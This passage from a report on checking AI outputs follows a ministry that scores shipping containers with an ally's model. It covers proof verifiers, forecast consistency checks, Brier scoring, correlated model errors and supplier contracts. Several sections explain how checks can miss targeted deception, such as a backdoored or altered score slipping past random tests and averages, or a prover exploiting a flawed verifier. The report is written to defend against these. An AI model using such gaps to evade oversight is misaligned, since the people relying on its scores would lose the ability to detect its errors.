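The verifier checks this sum and that 6 divides both 84 and 30. Any number that divides both must also divide the left side, so it must divide 6 and cannot be larger than 6. If the model answered 3, it could not find a matching pair, because every sum of this form is a multiple of 6. If it answered 12, the division check would fail. This verifier never accepts a wrong answer, so s is zero.

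The researchers trained a very small language model, with 6.3 million parameters, in four ways and tested each version on 1,000 new pairs of numbers.

| What the model trained on | Correct answers | Answers with a valid proof |
|---|---|---|
| Answers only | 99.8% | Not applicable |
| Answers and proofs | 98.8% | 60.3% |
| The same, followed by rewards for accepted proofs | 98.9% | 78.3% |
| Answers, proofs and the steps leading to each proof | 98.6% | 96.0% |

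The best version failed to prove 2.6% of its answers even though they were correct. A user would have to recompute those or ask again, which is a small amount of extra work for knowing that every accepted answer is right.

Each of these models handles only one task, and somebody has to write a verifier for that task. *Neural Interactive Proofs* (2024) trains the verifier too, which could extend the method to questions for which nobody knows how to write one. But a trained verifier can make mistakes, and a capable prover might learn to exploit them.

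Neither kind of verifier could confirm the ministry's risk score of 87, because no one can tell from a shipping record whether a container holds contraband. The score is a forecast, and the ministry can find out whether it was right only by opening the container.

### Logical consistency of forecasts

Comparing a model's forecasts with each other can reveal an error before anyone knows the outcome. *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr, 2023) gives the example of a model that puts Argentina's chance of winning the World Cup at 50%. To be consistent, the model must put Argentina's chance of surviving the group stage at 50% or higher. If its forecast for the group stage is 40%, at least one of the two forecasts is wrong, although the check cannot show which.

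In general, the tester picks questions whose true answers must obey some rule, asks the model each one separately, and checks whether its answers obey the rule. Fluri and colleagues found that GPT-3.5-turbo, when asked to make bail decisions, sometimes denied a suspect bail but granted it when they added a crime to the suspect's record. The ministry could run the same test by adding a smuggling conviction to an exporter's file, which should never lower the score.

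Even very strong systems occasionally fail such checks. Leela Chess Zero, a chess program far better than any human, should give a position with no pawns and no castling rights the same evaluation when the board is rotated or mirrored. On a scale from −1 for a loss to 1 for a win, its evaluations differed by more than 0.25 for 0.6% of 200,000 random positions. A search designed to provoke inconsistency found up to nine times as many failures as random sampling.

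Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, measured how bad an inconsistency is by the profit that a gambler could make from it. Suppose the cargo model gives a 50% chance that a container holds contraband and, asked separately, a 60% chance that it doesn't. Someone who could bet at those odds would be certain to gain. If p is the first probability and q the second, the guaranteed profit in their betting market is

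V = −2 ln( √(p(1 − q)) + √((1 − p)q) )

For 50% and 60%, V is about 0.01, the threshold Paleka and colleagues use for failing a check. The sum of 89% and 1% is also ten points away from 100%, but V is about 0.057 because a gambler's opponent loses more from an error near certainty.

They applied ten such rules to several forecasters. o1-mini, a reasoning model from 2024, failed the check on opposite outcomes 58% of the time on questions from prediction markets. Some rules were also a good guide to accuracy, including one that requires the chance of A, multiplied by the chance of B if A happens, to equal the chance of both. Violations of that rule had a correlation of 0.92 with forecasting error on the market questions and 0.71 on questions made from news articles. For the check on opposite outcomes, the correlations were only 0.60 and −0.36. The study covered only a few forecasters, and some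 of the correlation probably arises because better models do better on both measures.

A model can be consistent without being accurate. One that answers 50% to every question passes seven of the ten checks, including the one on opposite outcomes. When Paleka and colleagues adjusted a model's forecasts to satisfy particular rules, they obeyed those rules more often but did not become reliably more accurate. A cargo model that took 15 points off every score for the ally's exporters could pass every check of this kind. The ministry could not add a rule that the exporter's country must not affect the score, because smuggling may be more common on some routes than others.

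### Scoring forecasts against outcomes

Once inspectors have opened enough containers, the ministry can score the forecasts. The Brier score is the average squared difference between each forecast and what happened:

B = (1/n) Σ (pᵢ − oᵢ)²

where pᵢ is the forecast probability for container i, and oᵢ is 1 if the container held contraband and 0 if it didn't. Suppose the model gave three containers probabilities of 90%, 20% and 60%, and only the first held contraband. The squared differences are 0.01, 0.04 and 0.36, so the Brier score is about 0.137. Lower is better.

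The squares give a forecaster a reason to be honest. If the true probability is q and the forecaster states p, the expected score is

(p − q)² + q(1 − q)

which is lowest when p equals q. Absolute differences would not work, because the forecaster could then do best by always rounding to 0% or 100%.

Always answering 50% gives a Brier score of 0.25, which Paleka and colleagues treat as the score of random guessing. The ministry needs a stricter comparison because contraband is rare. If 5% of the opened containers hold contraband, someone who answers "5%" every time scores 0.0475 without reading any records. The cargo model should score lower than that. The ministry also has to convert risk scores into probabilities. If past inspections found contraband in 30% of the containers that scored between 80 and 90, it should treat a score of 87 as a 30% chance of contraband.

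Inspectors mostly open containers with high scores, so only the random inspections recommended earlier test low scores fairly.

Even a fair record does not cover the rare case in which someone gains by deceiving. Suppose inspectors open 500 containers in a week and find weapons in one. An honest model would have given that container a 90% chance of holding weapons, but a bribed contractor changed the estimate to 5%. The squared error for that container rises from 0.01 to about 0.90, which adds only 0.0018 to the week's Brier score. For a forecaster who always says "5%", chance alone moves the weekly score by about 0.009. The ministry could not detect the deception from the average, and the error would be counted only if inspectors opened the container.

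A deceiver who understands this will keep the other 9,999 records accurate. A long run of good results is therefore weak evidence about the one record an adversary chose, as with random tests for a backdoor. The verifier for common divisors avoids this problem because its guarantee holds for each answer separately. For forecasts, the ministry has to look for another way to detect the one bad score, such as comparison with a second model.

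### What a vote is worth

Suppose three models each decide whether to inspect a container, each is wrong 10% of the time, and the ministry follows the majority. If their errors are independent, the majority is wrong when exactly two models are wrong or all three are:

3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 0.028

A vote would cut the error rate from 10% to 2.8%. Now suppose half of each model's errors come from a cause that misleads all three at once, such as a convincing false manifest. That cause is present for 5% of containers. On the other 95%, each model is wrong independently with probability 0.05/0.95, or about 5.3%, so its overall error rate is still 10%. The majority is then wrong with probability

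0.05 + 0.95 × (3 × 0.053² × 0.947 + 0.053³) ≈ 0.058

Most of the benefit has gone. Adding models removes what is left of the independent errors but cannot reduce the shared 5%.

| | All errors independent | Half of errors shared |
|---|---|---|
| Majority of three is wrong | 2.8% | 5.8% |
| Majority of nine is wrong | 0.09% | 5.0% |
| A unanimous answer from three is wrong | 1 in 730 | 1 in 17 |

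The last row matters most to the ministry because nobody will look again at a container that all three models have cleared. Shared errors also reduce the vote's reliability most in these cases.

### Programs that people wrote independently

In N-version programming, which dates from 1978, several teams write the same program separately, and a vote among the programs decides the output. According to The Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026), cost mostly confined the method to safety-critical systems, but people have begun experimenting with it again because language models make programs cheap to write.

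In 1986, Knight and Leveson tested whether separately written programs fail independently (*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*). Students at two American universities wrote 27 programs from the same specification for a simple anti-missile system, which reads radar data and decides whether to launch an interceptor. The instructors told them not to discuss the work with each other. Each program had to pass 200 tests before the experiment began.

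The researchers then ran a million random tests on each of the 27 programs and compared the results with those of a heavily tested reference program. The programs rarely failed, and six never did. But on 1,255 tests, at least two programs failed together. If the programs had failed independently, their individual failure rates would have led to about 126 such tests, roughly a tenth as many. On two tests, eight programs failed at once.

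About half of the faults that Knight and Leveson found involved two or more programs. Four programmers assumed that comparing the cosines of two angles gives the same result as comparing the angles, which is false when a computer keeps a limited number of digits. More than one forgot that three points lie on a straight line when the angle between them is 180 degrees as well as when it is zero. Neither mistake came from the specification or from copying. Programs from different universities also failed together, and the program written by the most experienced real-time programmer shared several faults with others.

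The programs were short and most of the programmers had little professional experience, so the factor of ten may not hold elsewhere. Supporters of N-version programming criticised the study, and *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* responds to them. *Experiments in fault tolerant software reliability* reports a milder result from another experiment, in which fewer than 12% of 61 faults in 20 programs showed any positive correlation, and proper testing would have caught most of those. The two difficult shared faults came from ambiguities in the specification. Brilliant, Knight and Leveson (1990) analysed the original 27 programs further and suggested that minor differences in how people develop programs would do little to prevent correlated failures.

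### How often language models make the same mistakes

Language models have much more in common than those students did. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared 71 models' answers to about 14,000 four-option multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, whereas random wrong answers would match a third of the time. In a second dataset, with 349 models and mostly ten options per question, wrong answers matched 42% of the time, compared with 13% by chance.

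When both models were wrong, pairs from the same company agreed more often, as did pairs with the same architecture or a similar size. But in the first collection, choosing a model from another company lowered the expected agreement by only about two percentage points, from roughly 60%. Accuracy had a larger effect. The more accurate both models were, the more often their mistakes matched.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found the same trend among 130 models with a different measure. Two models that are each right 90% of the time will be right or wrong together on 82% of yes-or-no questions even if their errors are independent, so raw agreement overstates how alike they are. Goel and colleagues therefore compute

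κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If the two models actually agree on 94% of the questions, κ is 0.12/0.18, or about 0.67. The full version of κ also uses the probability that each model gives to each option. More capable models had higher κ, even when the comparison included only models from different developers.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured how much a whole panel is worth. Nine models from seven families read 1,000 pairs of sentences and decided whether the first implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. The correct answer was whatever most of 100 human annotators had chosen. If φ is the average correlation between two models' errors, a panel of k models carries as much information as

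k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

independent votes. The correlation was 0.391, so the nine models were worth about 2.2 votes. At that correlation, even a hundred models would be worth fewer than 2.6.

The panel of nine models was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for its best single member. On a second set of sentences, the best member beat the panel by 6.5 percentage points. When all nine models agreed, they were wrong in 9.1% of cases, whereas independent models with the same accuracy would almost never be unanimously wrong. Methods that give better models more weight recovered at most 11% of the lost accuracy. The human annotators often disagreed about these sentences, so some of the "errors" are matters of opinion, and a task with firmer answers might give a different figure. Still, Kohli found about two effective votes on four datasets, including one that involved choosing the better of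 two replies.

In the three-model example above, the correlation between two models' errors is about 0.47, somewhat higher than Kohli's, so the assumption that models share half of their errors is only moderately pessimistic.

Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, studied the case that should worry the ministry most, in which two models both accept a false claim. If the first model accepts a share p₁ of false claims and the second a share p₂, and their errors have correlation ρ, they both accept a share

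p₁p₂ + ρ √(p₁(1 − p₁)) √(p₂(1 − p₂))

If two models are each wrong 10% of the time, both are wrong on the same question 1% of the time when the correlation between their errors, ρ, is zero, and 3.7% of the time when ρ is 0.3. Disagreements with the second model would reveal 90% of the first model's errors when ρ is zero, but only 63% when ρ is 0.3.

Gorbett and colleagues tested 15 open models with 1.7 billion to 405 billion parameters, and read the models' judgements from their activations as well as from their text. With one method of reading activations, pairing models from different families lowered the correlation between the two models from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another method, that share rose from 8.4% to 8.9%. The two models' accuracy mattered at least as much as whether they came from the same family.

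### Where shared mistakes come from

A common base model is the clearest cause of shared errors. In Kim and colleagues' data, two related Llama models, one with added vision, gave the same wrong answer 97% of the time when both were wrong. Two products fine-tuned from the same base model may have different names and styles but still share most of its errors.

Distillation can have a similar effect, because a model that learns from another's answers also learns its mistakes. But it cannot be the whole explanation, because Goel and colleagues compared only models from different developers, partly to exclude distillation, and still found that mistakes became more alike as models improved. Their comparison would not exclude distillation from a competitor's model, which the companies mentioned earlier are trying to stop.

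Developers also train on much of the same public text, so a common misconception or a planted document may reach all of their models. None of these studies measured how much that contributes. In the ministry's case, the shared data may be easier to identify. If two companies trained cargo models on records from years when inspectors rarely searched the ally's exporters, both models could have learned the same skew without either company knowing about the other.

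Question difficulty explained only 7% to 14% of the lost accuracy in Kohli's main experiment, and Goel and colleagues found that models were only slightly more alike on harder questions.

Finally, the models read the same input. A manifest that describes weapons as ceramic tiles is likely to mislead any model that sees only the manifest, however different its training was.

### Choosing models for a comparison

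A different brand name is weak evidence that a model is independent. In Kim and colleagues' data, a Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, although the researchers knew of no public connection between them. A buyer who chose those two for variety would have caught almost none of these shared errors by comparing their answers. The ministry should ask each supplier which base model and data it used. If the answer is doubtful, the ministry should test whether the models share an origin.

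It should then measure shared errors directly, using containers whose contents it knows. Suppose it has records of 200 containers that held contraband, and the ally's model missed 40 of them.

| | Misses on its own | Misses that it shares with the ally's model | Of the ally's 40 misses, how many it would catch |
|---|---|---|---|
| First candidate | 50 | 30 | 10 |
| Second candidate | 60 | 12 | 28 |

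The first candidate is more accurate, but the second is a much better check on the ally's model. The ministry must also count how many containers each candidate flags wrongly, since a model that flagged everything would catch all 40 but be useless. With samples this small, the ministry should treat a close result as a tie.

The second candidate doesn't have to be a large language model. A simple statistical model trained on the ministry's own inspections, or a list of rules from experienced inspectors, will probably make more mistakes but be less likely to share the first model's mistakes. A source that uses different evidence would help even more. A container's weight or an X-ray image can show that a manifest is false when rereading the manifest could not.

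The ministry must also receive the two models' scores by separate routes. If both sets come through the same contractor, one who wants to clear a container can change both. Sending shipping records to a second provider also exposes them to another organisation. An open-weight model on the ministry's own computers avoids both problems, though it may be less capable.

### When the models disagree

Some safety systems treat disagreement between programs as a fault and move to a safe state without deciding which program is right. Knight and Leveson describe two examples. On the Airbus A310, two programs control the slats and flaps on the wings, and the system disconnects if their outputs differ by more than a set amount, because the crew can land safely without it. On Swedish railways around Gothenburg, the signals turn red when the programs disagree.

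The ministry's nearest equivalent to a red signal is to open the container. Doing so whenever either model gives a high score prevents one corrupted model from clearing a container alone. The ministry should not average the two scores. If the ally's model gives a container 5, perhaps because of a backdoor, and the ministry's own model gives it 87, the average is 46, which may be too low to trigger an inspection. A majority vote among three models has the same weakness if two of them share an error.

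This rule takes up inspectors' time. If each model flags 500 of the week's 10,000 containers, inspectors will have between 500 and 1,000 to open, depending on how much the two lists overlap. If they cannot open that many, they should start with the containers where the models disagree most about the most dangerous goods, then pick at random from the rest so that exporters cannot predict which will be skipped.

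Before suspecting anyone, the ministry should check that both models received the same record in the right format. If they did, opening the container will show which model was closer. If two hosts of the same model disagreed, a referee could settle the dispute by recomputing one operation. But two different models can give different answers without anyone cheating, and recomputing those answers won't show what is in the container.

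One disagreement between the two models means little, but a pattern of them may be important. If the models usually differ on 4% of containers but differ on 30% of those from one exporter, and the ally's score is nearly always the lower one, the ministry has a specific suspicion to investigate. It should therefore keep every pair of scores and compare them by exporter, port and type of goods.

### Why agreement is a poor measure of accuracy

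Models can agree and still be wrong, but the ministry may be tempted to judge them by how often they agree because opening containers is expensive. Suppose three models each classify the same 100 containers. Models A and B are wrong about the same ten, and model C is wrong about five others. The majority is right about C's five but wrong about the other ten, because A and B outvote C.

| | Actually correct | Agrees with the majority |
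|---|---|---|
| Model A | 90 | 100 |
| Model B | 90 | 100 |
| Model C | 95 | 85 |

C, the most accurate model, gets the worst mark. If the ministry then dropped C or gave its vote less weight, it would lose the only model whose answers could reveal A and B's errors. A developer that rewarded agreement in training would teach C to repeat those errors.

Something similar happens when one model grades another without an answer key. Kim and colleagues found that each grader overstated the accuracy of models less accurate than itself, because it accepted wrong answers it would have given too. It also understated the accuracy of better models. Goel and colleagues found that nine graders gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after allowing for accuracy. One of them, Qwen2.5-72B, marked 71% of a smaller Qwen model's answers correct and 67% of a Llama model's. On multiple-choice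 versions of the same questions, which had known answers, the smaller Qwen model scored 41% and the Llama model 51%.

Consistency checks can expose some shared errors without an answer key. Gorbett and colleagues ask two models to judge a statement and its opposite, for example that 61 is smaller than 72 and that it is larger. If both models accept both statements, both must have made a mistake. Suppose two models both accept the false statement in 10 of 100 such pairs, and in 6 of those they both accept the true one as well. The check proves that they share at least 6 errors. In the other 4 pairs, at least one model accepts the false statement and rejects the true one, which the check can't tell from a correct answer. The check would therefore miss nearly all the errors of a model trained to be consistent.

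The ministry therefore has to open some of the containers that both models have cleared. If it opens 300 of them at random and finds no contraband, it can be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of such containers hold any. At 9,000 cleared containers a week, almost 90 containers with contraband could still get through.

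## Relying on outputs from allied governments and suppliers

Intelligence services regularly act on reports from sources they cannot identify. An allied service may pass on a warning without revealing who supplied it, much as the allied agency sends the ministry a score of 87 without showing it the model. Analysts have developed rules for judging such reports, and some of these rules also work for model outputs.

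### How analysts judge a hidden source

Many NATO countries grade a report with a letter and a number. The letter describes the source, from A (completely reliable) to E (unreliable). The number describes the information, from 1 (confirmed by other sources) to 5 (improbable). Analysts use F and 6 when they have no basis for a judgement. They choose the letter and the number separately, because any source, reliable or not, can give a true or a false report.

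*Analytic Standards* (ICD 203, 2015) is a directive from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, which oversees the US intelligence agencies. It requires analysts to describe whatever affects a source's quality, such as its access, its motives and the age of its information. They must also separate evidence from assumptions and express probabilities in set terms.

| Probability | Term |
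|---|---|
| 1–5% | Almost no chance |
| 5–20% | Very unlikely |
| 20–45% | Unlikely |
| 45–55% | Roughly even chance |
| 55–80% | Likely |
| 80–95% | Very likely |
| 95–99% | Almost certain |

Confidence is separate from probability. An analyst with one weak source might judge an attack likely but have low confidence in that judgement. To avoid confusing the two, analysts are not allowed to put a confidence level and a probability in the same sentence. The National Intelligence University notes that ICD 203 did not define confidence levels, so agencies use the term inconsistently.

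Under ODNI's companion directive ICD 206, *Sourcing Requirements for Disseminated Analytic Products*, analysts should cite the most original source available and name the country of any foreign service that supplied a report. ODNI also encourages them to summarise which sources genuinely corroborate each other.

Under originator control, the service that produced a report decides who else may see it. This protects sources but can also prevent outsiders from checking the report. If the ally applied the same rule to its scores, the ministry would need permission to show the score of 87 to a court or to an institute in a third country. Before it receives any scores, the ministry should make sure the written agreement allows its auditors to see them.

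### When one source looks like two

Before the invasion of Iraq in 2003, the United States relied on a German intelligence informant, code-named Curveball, who described mobile biological weapons laboratories. The CIA could not question him directly until 2004, and then concluded that he had made up his story. A hidden source is even more dangerous when the same story reaches a government through two partners, because the two reports seem to confirm each other.

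Suppose 5% of containers hold contraband, and a source flags 90% of those containers and 10% of the rest. Before any flag, the odds of contraband are 1 to 19. A flag multiplies them by

0.9 / 0.1 = 9

The odds are now 9 to 19, a probability of about 32%. A flag from a second, independent source with the same accuracy multiplies the odds by 9 again, making them 81 to 19, a probability of 81%. If the second source only repeats the first one's report, the probability stays at 32%. An analyst who missed the repetition would call contraband "very likely" when the right term was "unlikely".

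Models make it easier to mistake warnings from two allies for independent evidence. The second ally may use the same company's cargo model, or its analysts may have read the first ally's scores and reworded them in their own report. Even two different models may share errors. The ministry should therefore ask each partner whether a model contributed to a warning and, if so, which version.

Allied governments may not always disclose that AI was used in what they share. ODNI's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025) requires US agencies to tell recipients when AI produced or substantially influenced the data they receive, except where this would endanger operations, sources or security. A warning from a US agency may therefore have come from a model even if it has no such label.

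The ministry can also create a feedback loop itself if it opens mainly high-scoring containers and sends the results back to the ally as training data. The next version will then learn mostly from containers that the last one scored highly. Hughes, Carter and colleagues describe this kind of loop in *AI and Strategic Decision-Making* (2024), a study for the Alan Turing Institute's security centre, CETaS. In such a loop, a biased model influences what data people collect, and then becomes more confident when it processes that data. Random inspections are not subject to this bias, so the ministry should mark which records came from them before it returns any to the ally.

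Two allies could check how many training records their models have in common without showing each other the records. They would use secure multiparty computation, in which parties jointly compute a result while each keeps its input secret. *Allies and Artificial Intelligence* (Lin-Greenberg, 2020) suggests this technique for analysing allies' sensitive intelligence. The computation would not stop either ally from entering false records.

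### Where the rules fail for models

A model's track record may be less informative than a human informant's, because the provider can change the model's weights or prompt without changing its name. One dated version of Gemini, as described earlier, behaved very differently within two weeks. A grade should therefore apply to one served system, identified by hashes, and expire when any part of that system changes.

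The grade should also depend on the subject. After several hundred random inspections, the ministry might give the cargo model a B for foreign exporters. If only a handful of the inspected containers came from the ally's own exporters, the model's grade for those exporters should stay at F.

A score can look like a probability when it isn't one. If a score of 87 means a 30% chance of contraband, as in the earlier example, the correct term is "unlikely", even though 87 looks like it belongs in the "very likely" row. The inspectors should still open the container, because 30% is six times the average rate of 5%.

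Analysts can ask a human source how they know something and then check the answer. A language model can also generate an explanation of its score, but the same system produces both, so the explanation is not independent evidence.

Lin-Greenberg points out that allies usually share finished intelligence, such as briefings, and leave out technical details that could expose their sources. A reader can examine the argument in a briefing, but the ministry receives only a number. He also warns that bad data from one ally can spread errors across an alliance's operations, and that an adversary will probably attack whichever member protects its data least. In May 2025, security agencies from the United States, the United Kingdom, Australia and New Zealand jointly recommended tracking where AI training data come from and using hashes and signatures to detect changes. These measures would help the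 ally protect its inspection records, but the ministry still would not know whether the records were originally accurate.

To study how officials respond to AI-based intelligence, Hughes and colleagues interviewed analysts and other government staff, then gave 16 senior British officials a fictional election-security crisis with made-up outputs from a classifier. All the officials were uncomfortable with models that nobody could interpret, and wanted other evidence to support the results. They thought AI was useful for starting an investigation but not enough on its own to justify high-stakes action. One said they "just didn't feel confident enough to make a decision".

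This was a small exercise, and the officials knew that researchers were watching them. Hughes and colleagues left intelligence from allies for future research. They also expect officials to demand less assurance as AI becomes familiar. They may be right, but familiarity does not make a model more accurate. The ministry should relax its checks only if the inspection results justify it.

### What suppliers have to disclose

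Article 53(1)(b) of the EU's AI Act, which has applied since August 2025, gives some customers a right to information. The developer of a general-purpose model (the Act calls it a provider) must give documentation to anyone who intends to build the model into their own AI system. Annex XII lists the minimum contents:

- the tasks the model is meant for, its acceptable-use policy and its licence
- its release date, architecture and number of parameters
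- the formats of its inputs and outputs, and their maximum size
- the tools and instructions needed to integrate it
- where applicable, the type and origin of the training data and how the developer selected them

The list of documentation that developers must give customers under Article 53(1)(b) of the EU AI Act does not include test results, a hash of the weights, or any evidence of which model answered a particular request. Developers must keep the documentation up to date, but the article sets no notice period for changes and gives customers no right to audit. Developers may also protect trade secrets. Most open-source models are exempt unless the Act classes them as posing systemic risk. Developers of systemic-risk models must report serious incidents to the authorities, but not to customers.

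The ministry would probably not receive even this documentation. If the company built its cargo model on another developer's general-purpose model, the documentation would go to the company. The Act also excludes systems used only for defence or national security, and exempts some foreign authorities that cooperate with EU countries on law enforcement. The ministry therefore has to get the information it needs through its agreement.

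US lawmakers have recognised the same need. A statute reproduced by CustomsMobile calls for guidelines on how intelligence agencies should write performance objectives into contracts for AI from outside suppliers and enforce them. The ministry's agreement could include these terms:

| Term | What it should require | How the ministry can check compliance |
|---|---|---|
| Version pinning | The agency serves one system, identified by hashes of its weights, prompts, filters and settings, until the ministry accepts another | Proofs or attestations that contain the same hashes |
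| Notice of change | 30 days' warning of a planned update, with new test results, and immediate notice of an emergency fix | Drift tests that raise an alarm when no notice has arrived |
| Audit rights | A named institute may test every version and recompute a sample of scores, and evidence that misses a deadline counts as a failed check | The institute's reports |
| Incident reports | Prompt notice of any break-in, routing error or fault, with a list of the scores it may have affected | The ministry's own log of records and scores |

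The 30-day notice period comes from the ODNI directive on AI, which requires at least that much notice when an expected change could seriously disrupt another US agency's work. A pinned version keeps its faults and is not updated for new smuggling methods. An expiry date on the pin would force both sides to test a replacement.

A company that breaks these terms may have to pay damages, but the ministry is unlikely to collect a fine from an allied government. A more realistic remedy is the right to stop using the scores immediately, but it helps only if the ministry can still select containers without them.

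### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

The US Department of Defense, which now calls itself the Department of War, began using Anthropic's Claude models in 2024, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026). Their dispute began when Anthropic refused to remove two restrictions on the models' use. Notice & Comment's *D.C. Circuit Review* describes these restrictions as involving lethal autonomous warfare and surveillance of American citizens. In March 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth designated the company a supply-chain risk under two statutes. Anthropic challenged each designation in a different court and got opposite results.

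Judge Rita Lin ruled in California on 27 August that the designation was unconstitutional retaliation. Her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) calls the government's record "slim". Thayer (2026) argued in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* that Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty a military faces when a vendor reserves control over lawful uses of an essential tool. Thayer was writing for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank founded by former Trump officials.

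A federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation on 25 September by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the department reasonably feared that Anthropic "might manipulate Claude's design" to stop it performing functions that the department considered necessary and permitted by contract (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*).

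The judges disagreed about whether a supply-chain risk requires bad intent. Anthropic argued that Congress wrote the law to target hostile states and similar actors, and that Anthropic is an American company with no ties to foreign adversaries. The majority held that the law concerns a supplier's actions, not its motives, according to *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) by CCIA, a trade association for technology companies. Judge Karen Henderson dissented, reading the law as aimed at deliberate subversion through deception. CCIA criticises the ruling for treating open licence terms as a threat. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, and the request was still pending in November, according to Krumins and Ligon's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026).

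Neither ruling settles how likely a vendor is to change a model against a customer's wishes. Pinning would partly address this risk, because a customer that had recorded a system's hashes could detect a change. It would not remove restrictions the vendor had already trained into the weights or written into the contract, so a customer has to find and negotiate those before signing. The case also shows that a government can cut off a supplier for reasons unrelated to any technical fault. If the ministry's ally cut off the company behind the cargo model, the ministry could stop receiving scores.

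### Chinese open-weight models

Some American companies use Chinese models that anyone can download. In October 2025 Airbnb's chief executive, Brian Chesky, said the company relied heavily on Qwen, Alibaba's family of open-weight models, and called Qwen good, fast and cheap.

Companies that run the downloaded weights on their own computers know which files they are running, and the developer cannot change those files remotely. They also need not send their requests outside the company. Customers of a closed American model lack these advantages, as do companies that use the developer's API instead of running the weights themselves.

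A model can behave badly even if the customer has its weights, as the tests of DeepSeek-R1's code showed, and an auditor may fail to find a backdoor in those weights. A developer's government could pressure it to plant a backdoor, so caution about Chinese models is reasonable for sensitive work. But a customer who chooses an American model still has to trust its developer and test the model's behaviour.

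### What the ministry should ask for

The ministry can now draw up a list of requests for the five claims behind each score.

| Claim | Evidence to request | What the ally can keep secret |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | A commitment to the weights, computed by an independent institute from the files it tested, and a proof for every score or, failing that, recomputed samples | The weights |
| Execution | An attestation from a guarded site that covers the prompts, filters and settings, with an institute's review of the code | The text of the prompts and filters |
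| Origin | A signed statement naming the developer, any base model and the sources of the data, with the number of inspections for each exporting country and year | The inspection records and the names of informants |
| Evaluation | Results from a secret test on the same committed system, with separate results for the ally's exporters | The weights, while the ministry keeps its test records secret |
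| Behaviour | An endpoint for unusual test queries, and an institute's report on the methods it used to look for backdoors | The weights and the details of the training data |

Intelligence services already share parts of secret reports through tearlines, which are versions that leave out sensitive details so that more people can read them. ODNI's *Maximizing the Utility of Analytic Products* (2017) requires agencies to write tearlines at the lowest classification level that still protects their sources. The ally could write a tearline for its model that includes the test results and inspection counts but none of the records. It should combine small groups in the counts, because if a table showed a single inspection of one exporter after a tip, the exporter might guess who gave the tip.

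The ally will probably refuse some of these requests. The ministry should press hardest for the commitment to the served system, because the test results mean little without it. It should also insist on hosting at a site that the ally doesn't control alone, since whoever has physical access to a server may be able to forge its attestations. The ministry needs less help checking the system's behaviour, because it can open containers at random, submit pairs of records that differ in one detail, and run a second model without anyone's permission.

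Even with everything in the table, the ministry should not let the scores alone decide any of the following:

- whether to clear a container that its own rules or an intelligence tip would select
- whether to seize goods, or to arrest or charge anyone
- whether to blacklist an exporter
- whether to cut inspections for a whole country, especially the ally itself
- whether to tell another government that the ministry has confirmed a suspicion

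A wrong decision to clear a container may never be discovered, and people who lose their goods or their liberty need evidence they can challenge. Adding a container to the inspection list is different, because a mistake wastes a few hours and inspectors soon find out whether the score was right.

For the consignment that scored 87, an analyst at the ministry could write: "Contraband is unlikely, at about 30%, but six times as likely as in an average container. We have moderate confidence in this estimate, which comes from random inspections of containers that the same version of the system scored between 80 and 90." The inspectors then open the container. If they find weapons, the prosecutor can use those as evidence against the smuggler and does not need the score.
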